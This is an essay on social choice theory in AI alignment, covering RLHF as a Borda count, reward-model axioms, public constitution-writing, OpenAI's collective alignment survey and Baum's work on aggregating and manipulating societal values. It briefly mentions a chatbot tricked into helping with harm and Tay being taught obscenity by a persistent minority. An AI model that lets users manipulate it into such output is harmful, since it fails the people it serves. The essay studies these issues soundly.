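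At the best fit, each output's predicted number of wins equals its actual number of wins, because otherwise raising or lowering its score would improve the prediction. An output with a higher score has a better predicted chance against every rival, so the scores must rank outputs by how often they win on average, as the Borda count does. The Borda count gives two points for first place, one for second and none for third, so A gets 60 × 2 = 120 points, B gets 60 × 1 + 40 × 2 = 140, and C gets 40.

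If we set A's score at 0, the best fit gives B about 0.31 and C about −1.24.

| Comparison | Raters who pick the first output | Fitted prediction |
|---|---:|---:|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

In both columns, A wins 60% of its comparisons on average and B wins 70%. The fitted model wrongly predicts that most raters prefer B to A.

In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved the link between RLHF and the Borda count, though the key equation was already in Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on ranking tournament players. The 2023 proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn evenly from all the outputs, and a separate score for each output that can take any value. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly.

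The last step of RLHF can turn a small lead in score into a large lead in probability. In the standard formula, an output's new probability is proportional to its original probability times *e*^(*s* × score), where *s* is the strength of the training. If the chatbot was originally equally likely to give A or B, with *s* = 10 it becomes about 21 times as likely to give B as A.

One can defend B as a compromise, since 40 raters put A last and nobody puts B last. Halpern and colleagues note that Borda favours broadly acceptable outputs, and that critics think this rewards blandness. The result is less representative in the sense that it is further from the raters' own rankings. The ranking B, A, C has 100 disagreements with them, while A, B, C has 80.

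B's lead is also hard to defend because a judgement about style determines what the chatbot recommends about theft. Without C, A would beat B by 60 to 40. B wins because all 100 raters prefer it to C, and they prefer it only because C is badly written.

Outputs like B and C, which sit next to each other in everyone's ranking, are called clones. Language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so clones are common in RLHF. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to outputs that closely resemble others. The remedy requires a measure of resemblance, and it works only if a small change in wording changes few raters' choices. In this example everyone notices the bad writing, and B would still be narrowly ahead if B and C shared the weight of a single output.

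Other technical decisions can also reverse the result. If C made up less than a fifth of the outputs drawn for comparison, A would have the highest score. A would also win if the developers replaced each split among raters with the majority's choice before fitting the scores, as many prominent projects do. The scores would then follow the Copeland rule, which counts how many rivals each output beats by a majority. A step that looks like cleaning the data can therefore change the voting rule and the resulting moral advice.

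### What pooled comparisons hide

Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't available to the reward model. They imagine a chatbot that advises American high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. RLHF therefore trains the chatbot to mention the grants less.

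Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of welfare when grant information takes up space, while the other 20% gain 10 units from it. Including the information raises average welfare by 1.2 units, but it loses 80% of the comparisons. Like rankings, comparisons don't record the size of gains and losses.

Hidden context can also come from the instructions given to raters. In one well-known dataset, some raters were asked to choose the more helpful output and others the less harmful one, and developers trained a reward model on both sets of answers to give each output a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of scores for each output instead, because a wide range can reveal a conflict. When they marked down outputs with wide ranges, the reward model was much less likely to favour responses from a chatbot that a user had tricked into helping with something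 harmful.

Real raters sometimes make mistakes, and they make more of them when one option is only slightly better, so their mistakes carry information about how much better it is. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study how much this information helps. They assume that each person's utility for an output lies between 0 and 1, and that each person chooses according to her own Bradley-Terry model. A number β determines how reliably people choose. At β = 5, someone picks the better output 99% of the time when the gap in utility is 1, but only 62% when it is 0.1.

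The distortion of a training method is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case. If each person makes one comparison and there are many possible outputs, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + *e*^−β)/(1 − *e*^−β),

which is about 2.5 when β = 5.

Suppose 2.5% of users get a utility of 1 from output A and nothing from any other, while the remaining 97.5% get nothing from A and 0.01 from every other output. The minority nearly always picks A, while the majority chooses almost at random, leaning slightly against A. At β = 5 these effects cancel out, and users split evenly on every pair of outputs. No method can then identify A from the comparisons, although its average utility is about 2.5 times that of the others.

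For RLHF, the distortion is at most the square of this bound, or about 6.4 at β = 5, if there is no limit on how far training can move the model. When the model has to stay close to its original behaviour, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. This can happen when raters mostly compare A and B with a third output that the model rarely produces. The scores then depend on how A and B compare with that output, even though the real choice is between A and B. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can get when raters compare outputs in the proportions the original model produces them.

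Another method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the lowest possible distortion, even when the model has to stay close to its starting point. It looks for a mixture of outputs that wins at least half the time, on average, against any other mixture, without using scores. In the petty cash case, it would always choose A. In the medicine example, where majorities form a cycle, it would give each policy a probability of one third.

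These results matter if the goal is to make users better off, but they are much less relevant to moral judgements. If 60 raters judge that the user should report the theft, there may be no such thing as the utility each rater gets from the chatbot saying so, as Adler argued about moral views in general. The proof that comparisons lose information about welfare doesn't show that they misrepresent what people think is right.

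### Can a reward model overrule everyone?

If every voter ranks one option above another, the Borda count always does too, but a reward model may not, because it has to score outputs that no rater has seen. It calculates each score from the output's features, so changing one score changes others too. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest case, in which the score is a weighted sum of features.

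The proof starts from three outputs, each with two features, which we can call bluntness and accuracy. Suppose all raters give accuracy a weight of 0.5, but 60% give bluntness a weight of 1, while the other 40% dislike it and give it a weight of −1.

| Output | Bluntness | Accuracy | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Fitted score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| X | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | −1.5 | 0.54 |
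| Y | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.27 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Sixty per cent of raters rank these in the order X, Y, Z, and the rest rank them in the reverse order. The best fit puts Y exactly halfway between X and Z, and bluntness alone can explain that pattern. The fitted weights are therefore 0.27 for bluntness and 0 for accuracy, although every rater values accuracy.

Suppose one of two new outputs is a full unit more accurate and 0.1 units less blunt than the other. Every rater prefers it, by 0.4 or 0.6 units, but the reward model scores it lower. Ge and colleagues show that this can happen even when the raters have compared the two outputs directly. They add slightly altered copies of the three outputs to the data. The raters all agree about some of these copies, but the differences are too small to change the fit.

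The theorem covers the Bradley-Terry model and a wide family of other ways to penalise wrong predictions. All of them can violate weak Pareto. They can also violate pairwise majority consistency, which requires the collective ranking to match the pairwise majorities when those form a ranking that the reward model can produce. Replacing the raters' votes with majority verdicts before fitting can restore pairwise majority consistency but not weak Pareto.

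Ge and colleagues designed another rule that satisfies both conditions. It uses a version of Copeland's method and considers only rankings that respect unanimous agreement. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports a practical algorithm that violates the two conditions less often than the linear Bradley-Terry model. The theorem shows only that violations are possible, and hundreds of raters will seldom agree unanimously about anything contested. Still, Mongin's point about spurious unanimity doesn't excuse this failure, because these raters all value accuracy.

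### The lottery inside RLHF

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, also assume that people value weighted sums of features, but they study the finished system's effects. A system's impact is the amount of each feature that its choices add, on average, compared with random choices. If a chatbot adds 0.2 units of bluntness and 0.1 of accuracy, someone who gives bluntness a weight of 1 and accuracy a weight of 0.5 gains 0.25 units of welfare, and someone with weights of −1 and 0.5 loses 0.15.

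Since welfare is a simple sum of impacts, developers can search for the system with the highest average welfare, or the one with the highest average among systems that don't harm any person or group by more than a set amount. Somebody has to set that limit, which makes the moral choice explicit.

Under their framework, RLHF can also work like a lottery among raters. Suppose raters always pick the output they favour, their answers carry the same relative weight on every question, and the chatbot faces the same mix of questions in use as in training. If the chatbot chose between outputs with the probabilities the fitted model predicts, its average impact would be the same as if a randomly chosen rater made each choice. This follows from the matching of wins. In the petty cash case, A would win 60% of its comparisons under either procedure. Minorities would get their way some of the time, as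 they do when a random person's weights decide.

RLHF normally goes further and pushes the chatbot towards the highest score, which replaces the lottery with the Borda winner. Unlike a lottery, this can reward raters for misreporting their preferences. If the 60 raters who favour A pretended to rank C above B, A would win, because it would keep its 120 points while C would get 100 and B would fall to 80.

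Wojtowicz and colleagues apply their methods to people's choices about kidney allocation, charitable food distribution, chatbot responses and trolley problems. When food is distributed among people who need it, "welfare" could have its ordinary meaning. For trolley problems, Adler's objection applies again, and "welfare" can only mean agreement with a person's answers. Limiting the "harm" to her would mean limiting how far the system departs from her moral view, which needs a different justification from protecting her interests.

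### From a sample to a population

Raters answer only a tiny fraction of the questions that users will ask. Qiu models each answer as a random person's judgement on a random issue. The aggregation rule has to choose among the systems that developers could build, each of which gives an answer on every issue. Qiu asks when a system that fits the sample will fit the population about as well.

What training aggregates depends on how flexible the available systems are. Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no issues, 60% of the population would say yes to each, and the sample contains one person's answer per issue. A completely flexible system could copy every answer in the sample, but it would agree with a randomly chosen person only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A system that had to give the same answer to every issue would answer yes and agree 60% of the time, the highest rate possible.

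Qiu measures flexibility by the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of issues on which the available systems can produce every possible pattern of answers. The number of pairs needed grows a little faster than this dimension, and roughly in proportion to 1/ε², where ε is the error we accept. With enough pairs, the system that agrees best with the sample will probably agree with the population at a rate within 2ε of the best available system's.

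Qiu's impossibility result for three or more outcomes also depends on which systems are available. Qiu calls an order such as "X above Y" privileged if, for every available system that ranks Y above X, there is another that differs only in ranking X above Y. If three or more outcomes form a circle of privileged orders (X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X), no rule that relies on samples can meet probabilistic versions of Pareto and independence and also reliably reach a verdict whenever the population isn't evenly split.

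The guarantee on yes-or-no issues is useful but narrow for moral judgements. Qiu's "population utility" is the average share of people who agree with the system's answers. If 60% of the population is wrong about an issue, a system trained on a larger sample will reproduce the mistake more reliably. The guarantee is also an average over issues, weighted by how often each appears in the sample. Suppose one issue in 100 concerns suicide and the rest concern etiquette. If 90% of people agree about suicide and the system gives the opposite answer, its average agreement falls by only 0.8 percentage points.

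The pairs must also be a random sample, but developers have often recruited raters through online labour platforms, which don't draw randomly from the population.

### What does a rater's click express?

A rater who picks A over B in the petty cash case may think reporting the theft is right. Or she may like firm advice, find A better written, or believe A fits the developer's instructions. The reward model receives the same click whatever her reason. She may also find both answers acceptable, and *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out that researchers have not settled what the aggregate measures when that happens.

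Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, distinguish three things that people call preferences:

| Kind | What it concerns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Personal (they say "welfare") | What is good for the person herself | "I would enjoy this" |
| All-things-considered | What is best overall, including for others and morally | "It would be better if the system did this" |
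| Elicited | Whatever the training method collects | A click on one of two outputs |

An elicited preference may reflect either of the other kinds, or neither. Developers often ask raters which output is more helpful, truthful or harmless. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the answers "goodness-of-a-kind" judgements. A rater can judge that one output is more harmless and still think the other is better overall, just as a judge at a dog show can pick the best poodle without wanting to own one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that RLHF, as developers use it, teaches a system to meet certain standards, and that calling this alignment with people's preferences is misleading.

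Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use this distinction to argue against giving everyone's answers equal weight. Suppose developers ask users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Counting the answers equally makes sense if the aim is to give users what they enjoy. But if the developers want to know whether the chatbot should generate these stories, all things considered, the count leaves out the copyright holders' claims. The researchers suggest that copyright holders might have a veto, because respecting them requires taking those claims seriously.

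The argument is strongest against treating answers to the first question as answers to the second. Counting writers' clicks ten times as much wouldn't fix that mistake. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object to equal weights even when raters answer the right question. If most raters don't notice a certain kind of insult, a system trained on their judgements of harm won't avoid it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest choosing more raters from the groups that such outputs affect, because those people have more to lose and tend to know more about the harm.

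This conflicts with the usual reason for asking people with a stake, such as the mother in the town, not to vote. The two ideas fit together better if we separate the question of how much an insult hurts from the question of how to weigh that hurt against someone else's freedom to speak. People who have been the target of an insult are often the best witnesses on the first question, but that doesn't make them the best judges of the second. Giving them more weight on the first improves the evidence, but giving them more weight on the second is a moral decision that the clicks can't justify.

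### Choosing the rule openly

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, a position paper by Vincent Conitzer and colleagues, is more hopeful about aggregation. They argue that developers who train on conflicting answers are already using a voting rule, so they should choose one deliberately. Conitzer and colleagues expect this to make the system fairer, improve its accuracy on questions of truth, and widen public acceptance.

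One proposal adds a step to RLHF. Several raters rank the same outputs, an explicit rule combines the rankings, and the reward model learns from the combined ranking. In another proposal, developers predict how each kind of person would rate an output, then combine the predictions for a simulated group that mirrors the population. Either method would let outsiders see which rule the developers used and argue about it.

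The choice can matter a great deal. In one of their examples, 23 voters rank three options:

| Voters | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count selects C, with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes, selects A. Ranked pairs, which ignores the narrowest majority in the cycle, selects B. Social choice theory can explain why the rules produce different winners, but whoever chooses the rule determines which option wins.

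Conitzer and colleagues disagree with Zhi-Xuan and colleagues less than the titles of their papers suggest. They don't insist on equal weights, and they ask whether the norms of democratic voting should apply to AI training. They also list as an open question how raters' "expressed judgments" relate to their "actual preferences". The benefits they expect from an explicit rule depend on the answer, because the rule won't help much if it combines answers to the wrong question, and accuracy is a reason to combine judgements but not wants.

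One of their suggestions would help with that. Raters would justify each ranking by saying how well the outputs satisfy principles from a fixed list, and the system would learn a separate score for each principle before combining the scores. In the petty cash case, raters could then mark C down for clarity without giving B any advantage over A on honesty. Someone would still have to write the list and decide how much each principle counts.

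## What does public input on an AI's principles represent?

Two AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, have asked members of the public to help with lists of principles for AI. Participants say how an AI should behave, or why, which gives the developers more information than a choice between two outputs. But the developers still have to choose the participants, combine hundreds of statements, and turn them into something a model can learn from.

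### Writing a constitution by vote

Constitutional AI, a method developed by Anthropic, replaces many human comparisons with a written list of principles, called the constitution. A language model drafts an answer, criticises the draft using one principle, and revises it. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) follows the same procedure and draws the principle at random each time. A model also compares pairs of answers using the principles, and its choices replace those of human raters.

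In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, let the public write a constitution for an AI model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes how the researchers recruited 1,002 American adults to mirror the population in age, gender, income and region. They screened out anyone unfamiliar with generative AI. They assumed this wouldn't bias the sample much, though only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT in March 2023.

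Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass / unsure" on statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could add their own after casting 30 votes. The organisers supplied 21 statements, and participants contributed 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers then cut the statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and requests that a constitution couldn't fulfil, such as reporting crimes.

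To choose among these, they used a measure called group-aware consensus. Software sorted the participants into two groups that tended to vote alike, one nearly twice as large as the other. A statement's score is the estimated share of the first group that agrees with it, multiplied by the share of the second. Suppose one group is exactly twice as large, and two statements each have 90% support overall:

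| Statement | Larger group agrees | Smaller group agrees | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| X | 90% | 90% | 0.81 |
| Y | 100% | 70% | 0.70 |

The product favours X because its support is even, much as Nash's rule favours options that leave nobody with very little. A "pass" lowers the score as much as a "disagree", so the measure doesn't distinguish people who withhold judgement from people who object.

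The cut-off was 0.723, so Y would have failed. The researchers set it by matching the number of ideas in Anthropic's own constitution, not by applying a theory of consensus. They counted 95 distinct ideas there and took the public's highest-scoring statements until they had 95 too, which made the two documents easier to compare.

They then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". This small edit can change the meaning, because someone can want a chatbot to be respectful without wanting the most respectful answer every time, for example when a blunter one would be clearer.

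*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process a kind of majority rule. Group-aware consensus protects the smaller group better than a simple majority would. Still, a statement can pass when more than a quarter of one group doesn't support it, and the finished model also answers those people.

### A public constitution and a less typical model

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions: one used the public's and the other used Anthropic's. The two documents shared about half of their ideas. The public constitution emphasised impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities more, and it described good behaviour more often than bad.

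The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the public model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why scientists think it was real, while the other declined to answer.

On political questions, the public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of American opinion, across the whole political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think it more often declined to take sides. That would fit the participants' judgement that a chatbot should be impartial. A model that followed this judgement would represent their view of how a chatbot should behave, but its answers would match their political opinions less closely.

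It is unclear how closely the model followed its constitution. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had not yet studied how closely such models follow individual principles.

### OpenAI asks about its own rules

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes a document called the Model Spec that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares these rules with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Participants had to be able to read English, and a third lived in the United States. Each person saw 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where values differ, ranked four answers to every prompt, explained the ranking, and scored criteria for a good answer. Participants did not review the Model Spec itself.

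OpenAI had its model GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and people agreed with the model about 80% of the time. This figure measures agreement with the model's rankings, not endorsement of the rules. The rules leave room for interpretation, and OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how GPT-5 interpreted them, so some of the agreement may reflect preferences the model had already learned.

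Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and a reasoning model turned these disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's staff decided which to adopt. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news report, the company clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. Participants also supported allowing more political content tailored to particular audiences and erotica for consenting adults, but the company adopted neither change. The Model Spec that OpenAI (2025) published in October contains the clarification and keeps both restrictions.

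OpenAI worried that a looser rule on political content could allow large-scale manipulation, a risk that participants judging single conversations had no reason to consider. This concern is a good reason to overrule them if the survey was evidence about which rule is best, but a weaker one if the survey was meant to give the public a say, because OpenAI could have explained the risk and asked again. The company did not check its final proposals with the participants.

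*Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) makes a similar complaint about other participatory projects, whose participants provide input but have no power over the finished model. *The urban right to AI* (2026) warns that organisations can adopt the input they like while keeping control of the agenda. OpenAI chose the prompts, generated the answers and made the final decisions, so its exercise was a consultation. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* similarly describes collective alignment as a mechanism for public feedback.

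### Criteria for one question at a time

In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released the criteria that OpenAI's participants had scored from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). The full dataset has about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, and many of the criteria conflict. A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated, mutually compatible criteria per prompt.

Compatibility is hard to achieve. One prompt is a request for help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". The short version requires the answer to have a neutral tone without personal opinions, but also to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many people would regard that affirmation as a personal opinion, which the first requirement rules out.

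The full version gives each criterion a weight equal to its average rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If 16 people give a criterion an average of 5, its weight is 5 × 2 = 10. If one person writes a new criterion that nobody else sees and gives it a 10, its weight is also 10. Hitzig and colleagues say there is no single correct way to combine the ratings and encourage others to try different ones.

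Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores on 982 people, who ranked new answers to 140 of the prompts. People preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time. The scores were better at predicting the group's average ranking, matching it on about 75% of pairs. So the criteria describe the group's average more accurately than individual members' views. The researchers recommend using the scores mainly for diagnosis and research, since any single score imposes a compromise on people who disagree.

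### Asking which value is wiser

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, argue that developers should collect values instead of preferences or rules. They define a value by what a person pays attention to when choosing and cares about for its own sake. Someone picking a restaurant for an evening with an old friend wants it to be open and to suit an intimate conversation, but only the second wish reflects a value.

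The researchers recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. A chatbot based on the language model GPT-4 then interviewed participants about what a good answer should consider and about choices they had made themselves. It summarised each person's value on a card. After the researchers merged duplicates, 85 values remained.

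Participants next read stories by GPT-4 about people who moved from one value to another, and judged whether those people had become wiser. One value counts as wiser than another in some context if a person who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other. The new value might clarify what mattered about the old one, or balance it against another concern. Where a majority agreed that the people had become wiser, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The resulting "moral graph" had 100 arrows.

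They used PageRank, an algorithm designed for ranking web pages, to find the best value in each context. Each value passes part of its score along its arrows, so a value scores high when other high-scoring values point to it.

Afterwards, 89% of participants thought their own value had ended up in a fair place. The value most common among women who had considered or had an abortion rose in the PageRank order as more people took part, but fell slightly when the researchers counted only direct votes. They take this as a sign that the method can find expertise without anyone naming the experts. The evidence is thin, since the value came up in only about 13 of the 60 relevant conversations.

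### Does the graph get round Arrow's theorem?

Klingefjord and colleagues suggest that knowing how values fit together could overcome some of the impasses of social choice theory, but they do not explore the idea. They cite Sen's argument for using richer information. They could be right in principle, because Arrow's theorem applies only to rankings.

Specifying the context resolves some disagreements. Suppose one resident says the town's doctors should be frank and another says they should be gentle. If the first is thinking of a patient choosing a treatment and the second of a patient in shock, the graph can include both values, whereas a single vote would reject one of them.

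When people disagree about the same context, the graph uses majority votes between pairs of values, which can form a cycle, as in the medicine example. The researchers found only one small cycle and ignored its arrows. They also left out conflicts they couldn't resolve, about 4% of the total. But the graph had few chances to show a cycle, because its 100 arrows can connect fewer than 3% of the 3,570 possible pairs of its 85 values. GPT-4 also wrote each story to make the change of values look like progress, so the votes may partly measure how persuasive its writing was.

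PageRank can rank the values even if there is a cycle, but it has other problems. Suppose participants judge A wiser than two other values, and B wiser than A. They then judge D wiser than A too. In the usual version of PageRank, a value passes on 85% of its score, split equally among its outgoing arrows. The table gives the scores as multiples of the lowest score.

| Value | Before the vote on D | After the vote on D |
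|---|---:|---:|
| A | 2.70 | 2.70 |
| B | 3.30 | 2.15 |
| D | 1.00 | 2.15 |

A now comes first, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. PageRank therefore violates independence, as the Borda count does. It can also violate weak Pareto, because A would still win even if every participant judged both B and D wiser than A. The researchers could instead select only values that no other value improves on, but B and D would then tie, and a cycle might leave nothing to select. The extra information can make disagreements rarer, but the group still needs a rule for those that remain.

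### Thick models of value

The same three researchers later developed the idea with a larger group in *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which criticises two common ways of representing values. The first is a preference ranking, which looks the same whether it comes from conviction, social pressure or addiction, and so makes a dispute over free speech look like a difference in taste. The second is plain text, such as a constitution or the Model Spec, which can mix values with slogans and gives little guidance on new cases.

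Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which restrict what can count as a value but leave people free to decide which values to hold, much as grammar restricts what counts as a sentence. Such a model should separate values from passing tastes, represent shared norms, and carry people's reasons over to new situations. The cards in the moral graph are one example. They acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical.

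Recording members' reasons would help a group notice when they agree for incompatible reasons, as in Mongin's bridge example, but it wouldn't settle what the group should do when two well-reasoned positions conflict.

The restriction on what counts as a value can also hide a conflict. When participants in the moral graph study offered a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", the chatbot kept asking questions until they gave a more personal answer. One participant said the girl would be committing murder. Under the winning value in that part of the graph, a chatbot should consider her relationship with her faith and her own conscience. This may be a good way to talk to her, and most participants whose own values lost endorsed the winning ones. But "abortion is murder" is a moral judgement, and the method sets it aside as a slogan. The participants agreed on how to advise someone about abortion,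 which doesn't settle whether abortion is wrong.

### Combining people's weights

Another approach is based on how important each value is to each person. Research from 2025 applies it to participatory budgets, in which residents help decide how to spend public money. The research combines residents' value systems using methods that range from utilitarian to egalitarian.

Suppose 60 of a town's 100 residents give medical need a weight of 0.8 and public enjoyment 0.2, and the other 40 do the reverse. The town can afford either a mobile clinic, which scores 10 for need and 0 for enjoyment, or a bandstand, which scores 0 for need and 12 for enjoyment. To compare them, the town could choose the weights that minimise the total distance from the residents' own weights, the total squared distance, or the largest distance from any one resident's weights.

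| What the town minimises | Weight on need | Mobile clinic | Bandstand |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Total distance | 0.80 | 8.0 | 2.4 |
| Total squared distance | 0.56 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Largest distance | 0.50 | 5.0 | 6.0 |

The first method is utilitarian only in that it minimises total disagreement, and it gives the majority everything it wants. The last is egalitarian because it protects whoever disagrees most with the result, so it would give a weight of 0.5 even if 99 residents favoured need and one favoured enjoyment. That is a strange way to find out which value matters more, though it might be a fair way to share a budget.

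### When accepted principles conflict

Huang and colleagues found little polarisation among their participants. On a typical statement, the gap between the shares who agreed and disagreed was about 75 percentage points. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), which analyses a survey dataset called PRISM, concludes that the search for a single aligned model rests on an "illusion of consensus". Both findings could be right, because people agree more easily on general principles than on what to do. The public constitution includes an instruction to choose the response with "the most good qualities", which hardly anyone could oppose but which doesn't resolve disagreements about what to do.

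All 100 raters in the petty cash case could agree that a chatbot should be honest and compassionate, but still split 60 to 40 on what it should advise. OpenAI's participants didn't weigh principles against each other, and Huang and colleagues left such trade-offs to the model.

If training draws one principle at random each time, how often the model practises a kind of advice depends partly on how many principles support it. Huang and colleagues merged similar statements so that repetition wouldn't give an idea extra weight. But kindness, patience and forgiveness are different ideas, and all three might support talking to the colleague, while only honesty supports reporting the theft. The model would then practise the gentler advice three times as often, although no participant had voted for that ratio.

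## Can aggregation replace moral reasoning?

Some writers on AI have hoped that designers could avoid making moral decisions, such as how much each principle should count. Since people disagree about morality, designers would set moral theory aside and build machines that act on what people collectively think.

In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Seth Baum (2020) identifies two proposals that reflect the hope that aggregation can replace moral reasoning. In "bottom-up" ethics, a machine learns right and wrong from the people around it, much as a child does. A superintelligent machine following "coherent extrapolated volition", which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, would work out what people would want if they were as intelligent as the machine, and act on the combined result.

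Baum gives three motives for such designs. People should have a say in decisions that affect them, designers may prefer not to resolve ethical questions themselves, and a crowd may judge better than any one designer. The first and last motives conflict. A designer who claims that the crowd gets better results needs a standard of "better" that doesn't come from the crowd, and choosing that standard means imposing a moral view on everyone else.

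### Three choices before the count

Before a machine can combine people's views, its designers have to decide who has standing (whose views count), how to measure those views, and how to aggregate them. A vote can't make these decisions from scratch, because it already needs voters, ballots and a rule. For example, American women first got the vote when men voted to give it to them. Baum concludes that designers can't simply "let the AI figure it out".

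Suppose a self-driving car learns from its passengers' habits how fast to travel. The passengers gain from a quicker journey, but the extra pollution affects people everywhere. Baum cites a study that found a self-driving car's energy efficiency per mile could vary by 13% depending on its programming. A designer who lets the car learn only from its passengers denies standing to everyone else.

Future people are harder to include. Suppose 60 of a town's 100 residents want to use up its groundwater, and the town decides to give a vote to each of the 300 people it expects to live there later. People alive now have to cast those 300 votes for them, and will therefore decide the result. The number of future residents also depends on whether the town still has water, so the town can't count the voters without assuming how the vote will turn out.

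Animals raise a similar problem. Robots already manage livestock in some places, and Baum warns that robots that learn their values only from humans could perpetuate the abuse of farm animals. Robots that also learned from the animals might treat them better, or even conclude that they should free them. But a cow has interests and, as far as anyone knows, no views about farm policy. A proxy who votes for her has to estimate how well off she would be under each policy and decide how much that matters. This is interest aggregation, even if the designer calls it a vote. Human voters could instead consider the cow's suffering in their own judgements, but then her treatment would depend on how many of them care.

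The choice of measurement can change the result just as much. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how people value future gains and losses, in which yearly discount rates ranged from −6% to infinity. At −6%, a harm ten years away counts for nearly twice as much as the same harm today, and at an infinite rate it counts for nothing. Some of the variation came from what people were valuing, such as money or health, but Baum attributes much of it to how the studies measured people's attitudes. Measurements can conflict even for one person. An environmentalist who drives fast will teach a car to speed if it learns from her driving, and to save energy if it learns from her answers about how she ought to drive.

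Designers could try to measure what people would think after careful reflection, but reflection doesn't always improve a view. Baum's example is the philosopher David Benatar, who reasoned carefully and concluded that having children is wrong. Most people would prefer the common-sense view he presumably started with. A designer who agrees with them is using a moral judgement to decide how much reflection to allow.

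Aggregation has the problems described in earlier sections and some new ones. Some people hold values that they refuse to trade for anything else. If one person thinks heavy pollution must never be allowed and another thinks nobody may ever restrict how people drive, a machine that adds up the strength of their views has to weigh one infinite quantity against another. It can cap both, but then it misrepresents both people's beliefs. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released in 2016, in effect gave people a vote each time they wrote to it, which let a persistent minority teach it to be obscene.

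Baum thinks these choices mean that designers can't avoid ethics altogether. He is more sympathetic to the idea that people deserve a say, since designers who consult the public impose less of their own morality than those who don't. That is an advantage, but designers still have to defend their choices about standing, measurement and aggregation on other grounds.

### Changing the people instead of the machine

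Someone who dislikes society's collective view can also try to change it. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum (2024) classes an action as manipulation if it alters the aggregate in a way that suits the person who takes it. He distinguishes changes to a system's design from changes to the people whose values it measures.

| Choice | Manipulating the design | Manipulating the people |
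|---|---|---|
| Standing | Give standing only to allies | Kill rivals |
| Measurement | Ask loaded questions | Forcibly assimilate rivals |
| Aggregation | Draw districts to favour one side | – |

For example, suppose five of nine people oppose a policy. If a designer puts three opponents in one district, and two supporters and one opponent in each of the other two, the policy wins two districts out of three.

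In the most disturbing case, a machine follows the values of everyone now alive, and an attacker changes those values by killing people who disagree. This is Sobel's worry that we could make ourselves right by killing dissenters, except that here the machine would also act on the result. Baum argues that past killings have already biased any such count. Indigenous peoples tend to give more weight to future generations and to the non-human world, and without genocide they would be a much larger share of the world's population, so a machine that counts only the living gives these values less weight.

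But designers can't simply forbid people to change one another's values, because teaching and honest argument do that too. They need a way to tell good influence from bad. Baum considers judging a manipulation by existing democratic decisions, by whether it improves standing, measurement or aggregation, or by a separate moral theory. Democratic laws usually forbid murder, but a dictatorship may have no such laws. A rule that gives standing to all living adults doesn't condemn murder either, since the victim no longer has standing. Then only a separate moral theory can explain why the killing is wrong.

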